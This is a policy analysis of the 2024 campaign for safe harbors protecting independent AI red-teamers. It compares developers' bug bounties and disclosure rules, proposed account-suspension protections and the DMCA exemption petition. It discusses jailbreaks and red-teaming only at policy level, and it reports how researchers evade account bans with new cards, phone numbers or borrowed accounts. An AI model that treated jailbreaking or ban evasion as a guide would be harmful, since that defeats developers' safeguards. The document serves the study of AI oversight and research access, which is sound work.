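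If the chatbot reveals a stranger's phone number during her test, she must stop testing, report the leak immediately and delete every copy of the number to keep her protection, as well as waiting the full 90 days. She loses the protection if she carries on to see how many numbers the chatbot will reveal. Meta has a similar rule and warns that continuing to access such data may demonstrate a lack of good faith.

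This rule makes sense for a leaking database, where one exposed record is often enough to prove the flaw, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues cite research on extracting training data from released models, and anyone studying how much personal data a model reveals has to collect more than one example. They list privacy leaks among the risks that make outside testing necessary, but their rules would let a researcher report a leak while making it very difficult to measure its extent.

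The proposal does little for outsiders who want to test whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly prompting a model for certain content can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even for red teaming. If such a test is illegal where a researcher lives, the developer's promise doesn't cover her, because it depends on her obeying the law. She could also be prosecuted, even if the developer was grateful for her report.

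### Costs, rules and other people's claims

The open letter demanded that developers "indemnify" researchers. In the example, this would have required the developer to pay the researcher's costs if the maker of the counseling app sued her, as well as vouch for her. Goldman also reported that the authors had called on companies to indemnify research, so readers of the press coverage might have expected this larger promise.

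The difference matters most to people who cannot afford a lawyer. But developers would probably have resisted a true indemnity, because it would have made them pay for disputes they did not start and could not control. GitHub, which makes promises much like those in the draft, tells researchers that it cannot "defend, indemnify, or otherwise protect" them from third parties.

A more serious weakness is that the promise depends on rules the developer writes. Longpre and colleagues partly limited this power by calling for well-established disclosure practices and a scope that includes all output the usage policy forbids. However, they also wrote that researchers' duties under a company's existing rules would still apply, and that their own list of those duties was incomplete. A developer could copy the four clauses and attach them to a disclosure policy that excludes most AI research.

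Anthropic's policy illustrates the risk, although the company has not adopted the draft. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the models' responses. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email but does not extend the promise to the people who send them. It can also change the policy at any time. A researcher who tested Claude for self-harm advice could follow every rule and still have no protection, because the policy does not cover her test.

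Even a generous policy covers only the developer's own claims. The disclose.io template, *Safe Harbor*, explicitly applies only to legal claims that the organization controls. Many others could have a claim over an AI test, including artists whose work a model reproduces, people whose data it reveals, and companies that build products on it.

The promise would not bind prosecutors either, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that it would protect researchers only from civil liability. The authorization clause might still help a defendant in a criminal CFAA case, since prosecutors also have to show that access was unauthorized or exceeded what the owner allowed. The clause would not help someone charged with creating illegal images. For such cases, they recommended that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors, which might require legislation.

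The draft was also written for the United States. Longpre and colleagues expected other countries' laws on this kind of research to differ substantially, and left it to future work to examine how a safe harbor could operate there. A researcher in Germany who tests an American chatbot could rely on the developer's general promise not to sue, but the clauses on the CFAA and the DMCA would not settle whether she is liable under German law.

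### The misuse objection

Facebook had raised the main objection to such promises years earlier. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect data automatically and create research accounts. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, claiming that it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of these tools. An AI developer could make the same argument. A request for bomb-making instructions looks the same whoever types it, and a public promise might give an excuse to anyone caught asking for them.

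Longpre and colleagues replied, as the Knight First Amendment Institute had, that malicious users would not qualify for protection under a test applied after the fact, so they would remain as liable as before. They added that the developer would still have to prevent misuse.

This reply is fairly convincing about lawsuits. Few people planning a crime would report their prompts to the developer, and fear of a civil suit probably wasn't holding them back. A dishonest user could report one flaw as cover while secretly exploiting another, but the promise would not protect them from being sued over the one they exploited.

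The reply is less convincing for publication. A researcher can follow every rule, wait 90 days and then publish a prompt that still works because the developer has not found a fix or people have already downloaded the model's weights. Other people can then misuse the prompt while the researcher remains protected. The same problem exists in software security, but it may be worse in AI because removing an unwanted behavior from a model can be harder than patching a program.

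Longpre and colleagues also recognized that developers would want to protect their intellectual property and sensitive data, and that letting in more outsiders would make it harder to ensure everyone followed the disclosure rules. They believed the benefits of wider research would outweigh any added misuse, especially with a well-designed safe harbor, but they wanted the trade-off studied empirically.

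In March 2024, researchers could learn little about the effects of a full legal safe harbor, because none of the seven developers surveyed offered one. Once some did, researchers could compare them with the rest by counting the flaws that outsiders reported and the cases in which someone misused a published finding. Misuse would be much harder to count because the developers hold most of the records.

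## The proposed protection against account suspension

A developer that has promised not to sue a researcher can still close her account or impose a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may send in a given period. Longpre and colleagues pointed out in their announcement that the legal safe harbor does not prevent either.

A researcher who tests a chatbot for self-harm advice could be safe from lawsuits and still lose her account after a few refused prompts, before she has found anything to report. A rate limit might not hinder her much, but it could stop another researcher from collecting the thousands of answers needed to show a bias.

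The authors thought account bans favored malicious users, because bans discourage honest researchers from investigating the weaknesses that dishonest people exploit. They did not explain why bans would deter researchers more than malicious users. Researchers probably have more to lose, since they work under their own names and need their accounts for other projects, while someone who wants bomb-making instructions can use a false name and abandon the account. But blocks on credit cards and email addresses hinder criminals too, and the authors had no figures on how many banned users come back.

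### The four commitments

The draft technical safe harbor opens with a promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, as long as the researcher follows the disclosure policy. This is weaker than the flat promise not to sue. The difference makes some sense, because a company sues deliberately, whereas automated systems can restrict an account by mistake. In the rest of the draft, Longpre and colleagues have the developer commit to four things:

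- It will not limit research on the ground that the research may be against the company's interests.
- It will offer a researcher access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals.
- It will offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse.
- It will reinstate researchers' accounts if it turns out to have penalized good-faith research.

The commitment not to protect the company's interests would be hard to enforce on its own. A developer that dislikes a study can nearly always cite the usage policy instead, so the researcher needs to see the developer's reasons and have someone else assess them. The draft requires independent review only for proposals, though elsewhere in the paper the authors say that an independent reviewer would "ideally" handle appeals too. The draft also does not say who decides whether a suspension was wrong, or whether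 the developer must refund fees, which Midjourney did not do for Reid Southen.

### Approving researchers beforehand

Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways of telling researchers from malicious users. In one, developers delegate the decision to organizations they trust:

1. The developer agrees on a set of partners, such as universities, government bodies and nonprofits.
2. It gives each partner its own API keys. An API key is a code that a program sends with every request, so that the developer knows whose request it is.
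3. Each partner authorizes the researchers in its own network.
4. If someone misuses a key, the developer can trace the misuse to the partner, which is responsible for it.

The authors expected partners to do this work in exchange for wider participation in red teaming. Developers would save staff time and keep some control over access.

The paper does not define the partner's responsibility, which could mean anything from losing its keys to paying damages. A university that might lose everyone's access because of one student would probably authorize only mild projects. Researchers would then feel the same pressure to avoid risky subjects, but from their own institution.

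"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggested a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program that already connected AI developers with nonprofits. Developers donated credits for their systems through NAIRR, and OpenAI had praised it for "opening doors for a diverse range of talents and ideas". The paper also proposed that NAIRR help choose the partners, starting with trusted academic organizations abroad and nonprofits such as AI2, MLCommons and EleutherAI, where one co-author worked. However, distributing credits is much simpler than vouching for people who intend to break a developer's rules.

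### The University of Michigan and Meta

Longpre and colleagues pointed to Meta's use of the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to its social media data as a precedent. The study they cite is a weak example because it came from a project on the 2020 US election in which Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw user data, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. An independent observer documented how much freedom the outside researchers had.

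The Meta Content Library, a searchable archive of public posts on Facebook and Instagram, is a better precedent. According to the Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta’s API Products* (2023), every application went to ICPSR, a data archive at the university, which oversaw an independent review. ICPSR then gave successful applicants access to the programming interface, and Meta gave them access to the version for ordinary browsing.

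ICPSR's work shows that a university can vet researchers for a large technology company, but vetting AI testers would be harder. ICPSR's applicants wanted to read public posts in a library that Meta had built for them. A partner in AI testing would have to judge whether someone using bomb-making prompts was doing research or trying to build a bomb.

The vetting could also be slow. In July 2025, Bellingcat's *Meta Content Library* reported a usual wait of two to four weeks, but three to six months for some applications, such as those needing additional reviews. An AI developer may change its model several times in six months, so the flaw a researcher wanted to study might be gone before she could start.

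The arrangement with Michigan also did not last. Applications moved to Meta's own portal on 8 December 2025, according to the winter newsletter of ICPSR's Social Media Archive (SOMAR, 2026). On the same day, Meta (2025) announced that CASD, a French center for secure data access, would review proposals independently. CASD was still reviewing all applications in April 2026, when Meta updated its description of the library.

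Meta kept independent review but replaced the reviewer. An AI developer could do the same, and a reviewer that knows this may hesitate to approve that developer's harshest critics.

Michigan still offers a secure computing environment for analyzing the library's data. Since March 2026, SOMAR has charged new users of this environment $1,000 to join and $371 per month of use, or about $5,450 for a full first year. The fees pay for computing, storage, security and staff, and researchers can avoid them by using Meta's own environment. An intermediary still needs funding, however, and Longpre and colleagues did not say who would pay the partners in their design.

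### Appealing after a suspension

Longpre and colleagues expected some developers to refuse to share decisions about access. Those developers could instead commit to a transparent appeals process, publishing their criteria and decisions. They would also answer applicants to their access programs within a set time and give reasons. Longpre and colleagues conceded that this would not bring researchers more resources, but argued that it would let the research community see whom a company was turning away and apply pressure.

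In an appendix, they sketched a procedure that combines appeals with registration in advance:

1. Before starting, the researcher files a form. It gives her name, API key, institution, proof of affiliation, fellow investigators, research focus and timeline, and lists the sensitive topics on which she will break the usage policy.
2. She reports any flaws through the same platform, so that the developer can connect them to the form.
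3. If the developer's systems flag her account, the developer looks for a form. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
4. If there is a form, the developer considers three things: whether the account belongs to someone at a recognized academic or research institution, whether the violations fit the registered topics and timeline, and whether there is evidence that she broke the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without reporting it first.
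5. If she passes all three tests and the developer still has concerns, it can suspend the account. It then contacts her institution or supervisor and explains why.
6. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies documented criteria within a fair time, such as 30 days. If necessary, the developer can ask the heads of her department whether they stand by the work.

The form is modeled on OpenAI's researcher access program and on a research interface that Twitter offered in 2021 and later shut down. Nobody has to approve the form, so a researcher could presumably start work the day she files it. But she finds out whether the developer accepts her plan only after it has flagged her account.

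The developer also applies the three tests itself, and can suspend a researcher who has passed them all. Even if the appeal succeeds, a month without access could ruin a student's project or make a researcher miss a conference deadline. The proposal could have reduced this harm by having the developer contact the researcher's institution before suspending the account, except in emergencies.

### A university group and an artist

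Suppose a university group registers a three-month study of whether a chatbot gives self-harm advice to teenagers. In the third week, the developer's filter flags the group's account. The developer finds the group's registration form, sees that the university is on its list, and confirms that the prompts match the registered topic and dates. The group has also published nothing early, so the developer leaves the account open.

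In the fifth week, a student discovers a wording that gets past the safeguards and tries it on questions about buying drugs. This is a sensible experiment, because a flaw that affects several topics is more serious. But drugs are not on the form, so the group fails the second test and the developer can suspend its account. The group appeals, the head of department confirms that the work is genuine, and the reviewer restores the account a month later. The appendix does not say whether researchers can amend a form during a project. If they cannot, they have an incentive to list every sensitive topic they can think of, which would make the test almost meaningless.

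An artist like Southen would fare much worse. If he comes across copied film images while using an image generator and starts investigating right away, he has not filed a form, so the developer can suspend him immediately. If he registers before his next project and describes his plan exactly, he still fails the affiliation test because he has no institution, and he cannot fix that himself. He would also fail the disclosure test if he posted his findings at once, as Southen did, but he could avoid that by reporting them first and waiting to publish.

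Southen, who co-wrote the paper that proposes this procedure, would probably not qualify even on appeal. The reviewer would presumably apply the same criteria, and no head of department could vouch for him.

### Researchers without an institution

The legal safe harbor protects anyone who follows the rules, whatever their job, but the affiliation test depends on who the researcher is, so it can exclude people the campaign meant to protect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues supported the open letter because they wanted journalists, civil society and "countless other communities", as well as researchers, to oversee AI systems. Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, said that "less elite" researchers were the ones who feared losing their accounts, while many in his audience had connections to the leading companies.

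Longpre and colleagues did not address this objection directly. They recommended a broad list of acceptable institutions, including major universities around the world and organizations with a record of trusted research, such as Masakhane, a network for research on African languages. That would help people at small organizations, but not people without an affiliation.

The paper's delegated design offers a better option for people without an affiliation, although the paper does not present it that way. Each partner can authorize its own network, so a nonprofit could lend its keys to an artist whose work it had examined. The artist would still have to find a nonprofit willing to vouch for him. The four commitments also do not mention affiliation, so a developer could adopt them with a different test for who qualifies, such as a history of properly reporting flaws.

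The authors later put more emphasis on vetting. The Stanford HAI brief of February 2025, which six of them wrote, describes the technical safe harbor as protection for "vetted researchers" and suggests that outside reviewers help with the vetting. It still proposes the legal safe harbor for anyone who does good-faith research and follows the disclosure rules.

Existing intermediaries can apply strict tests of affiliation. According to its guide for applicants, SOMAR requires the lead researcher to have an institutional email address and profile page, and does not accept Gmail addresses, LinkedIn profiles or personal websites as proof. The institution must be academic, or a nonprofit that does scientific or public interest research. For the most sensitive datasets, the lead researcher also needs a terminal degree, such as a PhD or a law degree, and the institution's legal representative must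 sign an agreement. Most of these agreements take up to six weeks, and some take three months.

Applicants can select "independent researcher" as their role on SOMAR's form, but they still need an affiliation. A reporter at a commercial newspaper would apparently not qualify. In a letter on US Senator Chris Coons's website, Meta wrote that people without an academic or nonprofit affiliation could use its business tools instead of the Content Library, or "partner with third-parties".

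Some of these requirements exist to protect the personal data of social media users, which AI testing often doesn't involve. But a university responsible for misuse of its keys might well ask for similar proof.

### Costs and abuse

Longpre and colleagues presented both designs as ways to get independent judgment without straining companies' resources. Delegation would move much of the work to the partners. But under the appendix's procedure, the developer's staff would still have to compare flagged prompts with research plans, write to supervisors and respond to appeals. Registered researchers would be a tiny share of users, so the total workload might be modest, but Longpre and colleagues did not estimate it.

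Longpre and colleagues noted that disclosure policies often restrict what researchers may publish about a company's trade secrets. An independent appeal could also expose those secrets, because the reviewer needs to know what triggered a suspension. The developer may not want to reveal its detection methods, since anyone who learned them could evade detection. A confidentiality agreement with the reviewer would reduce that risk, but other researchers would learn less about how the company makes its decisions.

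Registration would also require researchers to disclose their plans to a company whose staff study the same problems. Longpre said in his talk that academics want to post their findings before someone else does. They may therefore be reluctant to register. The developer would also know which API keys belonged to testers, and could give those accounts a more cautious version of its system. The paper does not discuss either risk. Researchers could check for special treatment by repeating some prompts from an unregistered account, but the developer could then suspend that account.

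Some people would register dishonestly. Longpre and colleagues thought that involving the institution would probably rule out "the vast majority of malicious actors". This is plausible for strangers who invent an affiliation, since one email to the department would expose them. Involving the institution would be less effective against a real student with bad intentions, or someone who stole a researcher's key and kept to the registered topics. Longpre called researchers' compliance with the rules "verifiable", but while a developer can check whether someone tested the right system and reported a flaw, it can't easily check what else that person did with the answers.

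Developers might also choose partners that were unlikely to embarrass them. The paper acknowledged that delegation could have "severe limitations" if companies picked only a few partners or excluded critical ones, so it proposed involving NAIRR in the choice, which would make it harder to leave out a critic quietly. But NAIRR relied on developers to donate credits and could not force them to take part, so it would have had limited power to insist on a partner they disliked.

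### Earlier designs and the question of a pilot

Independent reviewers were also central to two earlier proposals, the Stanford group's 2022 review board and Bucknall and Trager's 2023 research interface. Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, two of the four people who proposed the board, later helped write the safe harbor paper.

Longpre and colleagues described the keys that partners would provide under delegated authorization as essentially a "researcher API", but they divided the reviewing among many organizations. A researcher whom one partner turned down could therefore try another, though a single board could apply one standard to everyone.

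The earlier proposals also went further on access, since the board would have considered requests for more access than ordinary users get. The technical safe harbor mainly lets researchers keep an ordinary account when their tests break the usage policy. Longpre and colleagues called this safe harbor a precondition for wider use of earlier, deeper or subsidized access. Deeper access is of little use to researchers if the developer can withdraw it as soon as they find something embarrassing.

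There is little sign that a developer or NAIRR tried either design. In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues described the NAIRR pilot only as a way for companies to provide computing credits. Eight months later, the Stanford HAI brief still presented outside review as something companies could adopt. Neither document mentions a trial, and although a small or private one might have been left out, the authors would have had good reason to cite a successful test of their own idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still recommends that safe harbors protect researchers from account suspensions, and notes that developers could promise much of this protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

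## How the developers answered, January 2024 to February 2025

OpenAI is the only developer known to have changed a policy because of the campaign, and it did so about five weeks before the open letter came out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Cohere, Inflection and Microsoft are not known to have replied publicly to the letter. Mearian asked OpenAI and Google for a response, and neither had an immediate comment.

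Some of the companies were talking to the researchers in private, so this silence does not amount to a refusal. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, the paper's second author, described those talks in March 2024 in VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*. He said most of the companies had "just been looking at the proposal". Most of the people the authors had approached were willing to talk, but he did not think any company had firmly committed to a safe harbor. OpenAI's change suggested to him that companies might compromise with the campaign.

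Kapoor did not say which other companies were talking, so it is unclear whether Midjourney, which had suspended the most researchers, was among them. Shayne Longpre told the same outlet that the group wanted to work with companies. Researchers who still hope to persuade a company have a reason not to publicize its refusal, so some refusals may have gone unreported.

### OpenAI's amendment of January 2024

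OpenAI's safe harbor for outside testers is part of the policy for its bug bounty, which it runs through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts such programs. When the bounty launched, OpenAI excluded "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" unless they also had a verifiable effect on security, according to TechTarget. A tester who got ChatGPT to write hate speech would therefore earn nothing, and the safe harbor would not protect them either, because it covered only traditional security problems.

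OpenAI extended its safe harbor in late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the campaign's paper. Longpre and colleagues quoted the additions as "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but neither phrase appears in the policy OpenAI publishes on Bugcrowd. OpenAI promises "Safe Harbor protection" there for "model issues research" that follows the policy, and adds in the next sentence that it may, "in some very limited cases", reward "academic research related to model safety".

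The published wording is better for testers than the authors' version of it. A lawyer could read "model vulnerability" as a security hole, but "Model issues" is OpenAI's heading for a list that includes jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), getting the model to "say bad things", and getting it to write malicious code. These are the tests that the usage policy forbids and the campaign wanted to protect. The word "academic" applies only to the rewards, so an artist or a journalist could also claim the protection.

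OpenAI's exact wording in January is hard to establish. Longpre and colleagues quoted "academic research related to model safety" in a note to their March survey, so the sentence about rewards probably dates from the original change. "Model vulnerability research" may have been OpenAI's first wording or a paraphrase by Longpre and colleagues.

The evidence that OpenAI acted because of the draft comes from the researchers, who had an interest in showing that their proposal worked. OpenAI is not known to have explained its reasons. The researchers' claim is still probably true, because they were in contact with the company, they made the claim publicly while hoping for further concessions, and the change fits the draft closely.

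### What the amendment left unclear

Longpre and colleagues called the new safe harbor the closest to a full one, but wrote that "some ambiguity remains as to the scope of protected activities". They did not say what the ambiguity was. Their appendix lists OpenAI among the companies whose safe harbors cover only security research, which is inconsistent with its description of the January extension two sentences later.

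Some of the difficulties become clear if the researcher who tests for self-harm advice chooses ChatGPT and tries to follow OpenAI's policy as published:

- **Scope.** OpenAI calls jailbreaks "out of scope" and tells researchers to test only systems that are in scope. The sensible reading is that a jailbreak merely earns no bounty, since otherwise the promise about model issues would protect almost nothing. But the researcher has to work that out herself.
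- **Reporting.** The rules tell her to use the Bugcrowd program for communication about vulnerabilities. Further down, OpenAI forbids her to report model issues there and sends her to a feedback form.
- **Publication.** She must keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorizes their release. The team "aims" to do this within 90 days, but OpenAI does not say what happens if it takes longer. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to a jailbreak reported through the feedback form.

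The bounty policy also takes precedence over any other agreement it conflicts with. OpenAI's usage policy forbids her prompts, but if she follows the bounty policy, she could argue that the ban does not apply to her research.

Her account is less protected. OpenAI based its policy on the disclose.io template, which deals with legal claims. Telling researchers they are "authorized" to test makes a suspension harder to justify, but it doesn't promise to leave the account open. The amendment therefore partly provided the legal safe harbor and apparently did little to provide the technical one.

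OpenAI's rules had also influenced the campaign. Longpre and colleagues referred readers to them for a longer list of researchers' duties, and several duties in their own draft are worded almost identically. But where OpenAI required authorization before researchers published their findings, the draft let them publish after a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days. OpenAI's published policy still requires authorization.

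OpenAI did not reply to the authors' email about research exemptions, which they had sent to an address for papers. They do not say whether they sent it before or after the amendment. An unanswered message to a general address is weak evidence of reluctance, particularly when someone else at the company was reading their draft. But even after the amendment, researchers still had no plain statement from OpenAI that the forbidden prompts were allowed for research.

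In February 2024, a few weeks after widening its safe harbor, OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had hacked its products. This was consistent with the new policy, because the Times had tested the products before the change and had put the results in a lawsuit without first reporting them to OpenAI and waiting for permission to publish, as the safe harbor requires. A newspaper collecting evidence against OpenAI would still have difficulty meeting those conditions.

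Even an unclear promise of safe harbor can be useful to a university researcher, because it gives the university's lawyers something written to rely on. In Stanford HAI's February 2025 brief, six of the paper's authors note that some research organizations review projects for legal problems beforehand, and that a developer's terms of service may deter those organizations.

If a researcher finds a wording that defeats ChatGPT, however, OpenAI's promise does not cover testing whether the same wording also defeats Gemini. Longpre said in his October 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that a person who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may also not know which companies to tell, or whom to contact at each one.

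### Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks

Anthropic started a "model safety bug bounty" after the paper came out. According to the Stanford HAI brief, it rewards "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" that could expose weaknesses in high-risk areas, such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards on many questions.

No known evidence ties this bounty to the campaign. The brief credits its authors' draft with OpenAI's change, but says only that Anthropic's program came later. They would have had good reason to claim credit for that program too if they had evidence.

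The bounty was also narrow. Its brief does not list self-harm advice, bias or copied film images among its areas. It also does not specify who could take part. People testing outside the program had no legal promise to rely on, because Anthropic's disclosure policy still excluded adversarial testing.

Anthropic paid for some jailbreaks but gave no protection to people who looked for them uninvited. OpenAI promised a safe harbor to anyone who followed its rules, though it generally paid nothing for jailbreaks. OpenAI's policy was closer to what the campaign had asked for, which was protection rather than payment.

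### Google, Meta and Microsoft

A year after the companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not cover jailbreaks or attempts to get a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch, thought the pledge to encourage outside reports of flaws was so vague that such a bounty "arguably complies with the commitment".

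Stein-Perlman also criticized OpenAI for leaving model issues out of its bounty. That is nearly right, although OpenAI allowed for rewards in rare cases. Its safe harbor also covered research that the bounty did not pay for, which was the most important change of the year.

Google had said in 2023 that it would expand its bounties to reward research on AI safety, so its exclusion of jailbreaks in mid-2024 is somewhat surprising. It may have meant a narrower kind of safety research. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since Longpre put Google's bounty payments at more than $12 million a year. Google did not immediately comment on the letter and is not known to have done so later. It is also not known to have changed its legal protection for researchers in this period.

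Meta is not known to have answered the letter or changed its existing safe harbor because of it. In early 2025 the brief still quoted Meta's "sole discretion" clause.

Microsoft was not one of the seven developers in the survey, and it is unclear whether the company received the letter. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose stated aims included enabling "independent, standardized evaluations". In their June 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues accused Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI of blocking some requests and limiting their models' functions to keep researchers from finding problems. They gave no evidence of that motive, and a company might block the same requests simply to stop misuse.

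### Midjourney, Cohere and Inflection

Midjourney's known changes to its terms left testers in the same position or a worse one. The company added its prohibition on trying to infringe before the letter, and kept it in the rewritten terms that were in place by March 2024. Neither change is known to be a response to the campaign. Reid Southen told VentureBeat that his three bans had cost him nearly $300, and that the first came within eight hours of his investigating and posting his results. He also said that Midjourney had changed its terms without informing users. The company is not known to have commented on his case or on research exemptions.

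Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks before the letter, so that permission was not a response to it. There is no sign that Cohere added a legal promise during the following year. Inflection is not known to have responded to the letter or changed its policies.

The table gives each developer's latest known position up to February 2025. The entries for Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney rely largely on the early 2024 survey.

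| Developer | Payment for jailbreaks | Protection for uninvited tests of model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only in very limited cases, for academic research | Legal safe harbor for research that follows its policy |
| Anthropic | For some universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas | None |
| Google | None | None known |
| Meta | None | Some attacks, such as extracting training data, at Meta's discretion |
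| Microsoft | None | Unknown |
| Midjourney | No bounty | None known |
| Cohere | No bounty | Permission in the usage policy, without a legal promise |
| Inflection | No bounty | None known |

### Reasons for caution

OpenAI said publicly that it kept model safety problems out of its bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. This is a reasonable argument against paying for each jailbreak. A company can patch a leaking server and close the report, but a chatbot that refuses one wording of a dangerous question may still answer another. The argument is not a reason to sue or suspend the person who found the wording, and OpenAI did not use it as one. The company later offered to pay for at least some of these problems through a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that need not be security vulnerabilities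 (OpenAI, 2026).

The companies' reasons for refusing protection are known only secondhand. Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that some companies supported a safe harbor but that "many legal teams are risk averse", especially when no law required one. Multiple companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

This is the clearest evidence of refusal in the period, but the memo names none of the companies, so the answer cannot be matched to any of the eight developers. Its authors were also asking Congress to legislate, and a report that companies would not act voluntarily helped their case. But they had spoken to companies directly, and they included the less convenient fact that some were supportive.

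The lawyers' specific fears are not in the memo. A public promise would limit the claims a company could bring later, even against someone whose bad intentions became clear only after publication. A company that made the promise alone might also attract more embarrassing findings than its rivals. A law binding all of them would remove that disadvantage, which may be why some preferred to wait for one.

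Kapoor accepted that companies could have good reasons to ban some uses of their systems, but he objected to applying the same terms to malicious users and safety researchers. Longpre thought the letter's requests were "really an easy lift". That may be true of the engineering and the cost, but a company's lawyers would look at the legal claims it had to give up.

In the same talk, more than seven months after the letter, Longpre said AI researchers had "very little to no legal protections, voluntary or otherwise". OpenAI's amendment had given them some protection, though very little.

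### The Stanford brief of February 2025

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence published *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* on 13 February 2025. Its main finding was that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation at the time.

The brief mostly repeats the early 2024 survey, although it uses the word "currently". Its chart covers the same seven systems, including Claude 2 and Llama 2, which Anthropic and Meta had replaced by then. Klyman and colleagues had used a chart with the same title and source in their memo eight months earlier. The brief also introduces its findings about company policies with the words "at the time of our study".

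They did update parts of the text. They replaced their earlier quotations from OpenAI's policy with phrases that match the published wording, which suggests that someone had reread the policy. They also added Anthropic's bounty and listed Anthropic, along with OpenAI and Cohere, as an exception to the pattern of companies protecting only security research. This was generous to Anthropic, because offering a bounty for some jailbreaks does not commit a company to not punishing people who look for others.

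Other passages in the brief do not reflect the changes. The brief repeats the memo's claim that companies do not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. For ChatGPT, this seems to conflict with OpenAI's safe harbor for model issues, which the brief describes two pages later. The brief also now names only Meta as an example of a company that reserves sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith, although Anthropic still did too.

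The brief is therefore weak evidence that anyone rechecked all seven developers in 2025, but its main finding is very likely correct for four of them. OpenAI had not clearly promised to leave researchers' accounts open, Anthropic excluded adversarial testing, Meta kept its discretion, and Midjourney still prohibited attempts to infringe. For Google, Cohere and Inflection, the finding depends mostly on policies that the authors had read roughly a year earlier.

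## The attempt to win protection from governments

A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise, and the promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies with their own claims. Some developers had also told the campaign's organizers that they would not change their policies until a government forced them to. The organizers therefore turned to the US government as well. In March 2024 they backed a request for an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans circumventing access controls, and in June they asked Congress for legislation.

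### A petition for research on bias

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions from section 1201's ban for particular uses of copyrighted works, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who directs the US Copyright Office. Anyone who wants a new exemption must show that the ban is hindering a lawful use, or is likely to do so in the next three years. Security researchers already had an exemption.

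An exemption applies even if the software's owner objects, so it is stronger than a company's voluntary promise. But it is also much narrower, because the company can still close the researcher's account, or sue for breach of contract or under the CFAA.

The organizers joined a case that Weiss had started with *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. Petitions were due by 25 August 2023, more than six months before the open letter. Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases", and to share the findings and methods. Under the safeguards he proposed, researchers would have to protect personal data, work with developers on the biases they discovered, and show that they mainly intended to find and address bias.

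Jonathan Weiss did not name an access control that had blocked anyone or a project abandoned because of the ban. The form asked only for a short description, but his supporters never fully made up for the omission, and it became the main weakness of the case.

HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy filed the first comments supporting the proposal, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). They wanted the proposed exemption to cover other harmful outputs as well as bias, because the existing exemption for security research might not protect someone who manipulates a chatbot into racial discrimination. The Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy also wanted to include AI systems that do not generate text or images. Weiss endorsed their comments and said he meant the exemption to cover copyright infringement, synthetic content and sexual imagery too.

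Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Sayash Kapoor then filed a joint reply with Arvind Narayanan, Aleksandra Korolova and Peter Henderson. The last comments were due on 19 March 2024, two weeks after the open letter. The six researchers supported the Hacking Policy Council's draft but replaced "alignment research" with "trustworthiness research", which they considered a more common and broader term, and the council adopted the change. The researchers also submitted the campaign's safe harbor proposal as evidence.

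In their reply, they described how researchers get around suspensions by opening a new account with another credit card and phone number, or by borrowing a colleague's account. They wrote that the risk of losing an account might "by itself" deter researchers, and that possible liability under section 1201 added to the deterrent. Their opponents, and later the Copyright Office, emphasized the point about the risk of account loss.

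### Supporters and opponents

None of the AI developers in the campaign's survey opposed the petition in its own name. The opponents were ACT (an association of app developers), the two organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group of entertainment and news associations that included the Motion Picture Association.

Most opponents were worried about things other than chatbots. The disc licensors pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might let people break the protection on films. Steven Englund, who represented the entertainment and news associations, said the proposal could cover "any computer under the sun". The supporters had invited this objection by extending a petition about bias to nearly all AI.

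The opponents' other objection was harder to answer. They said the researchers had not identified any access control they needed to circumvent, and that the obstacle was the companies' terms of use. At a hearing on 17 April 2024, Englund said that if fear of breaking the terms was killing projects, "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists nine panelists, including Longpre and Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy, the early advocate of bug bounties for algorithms.

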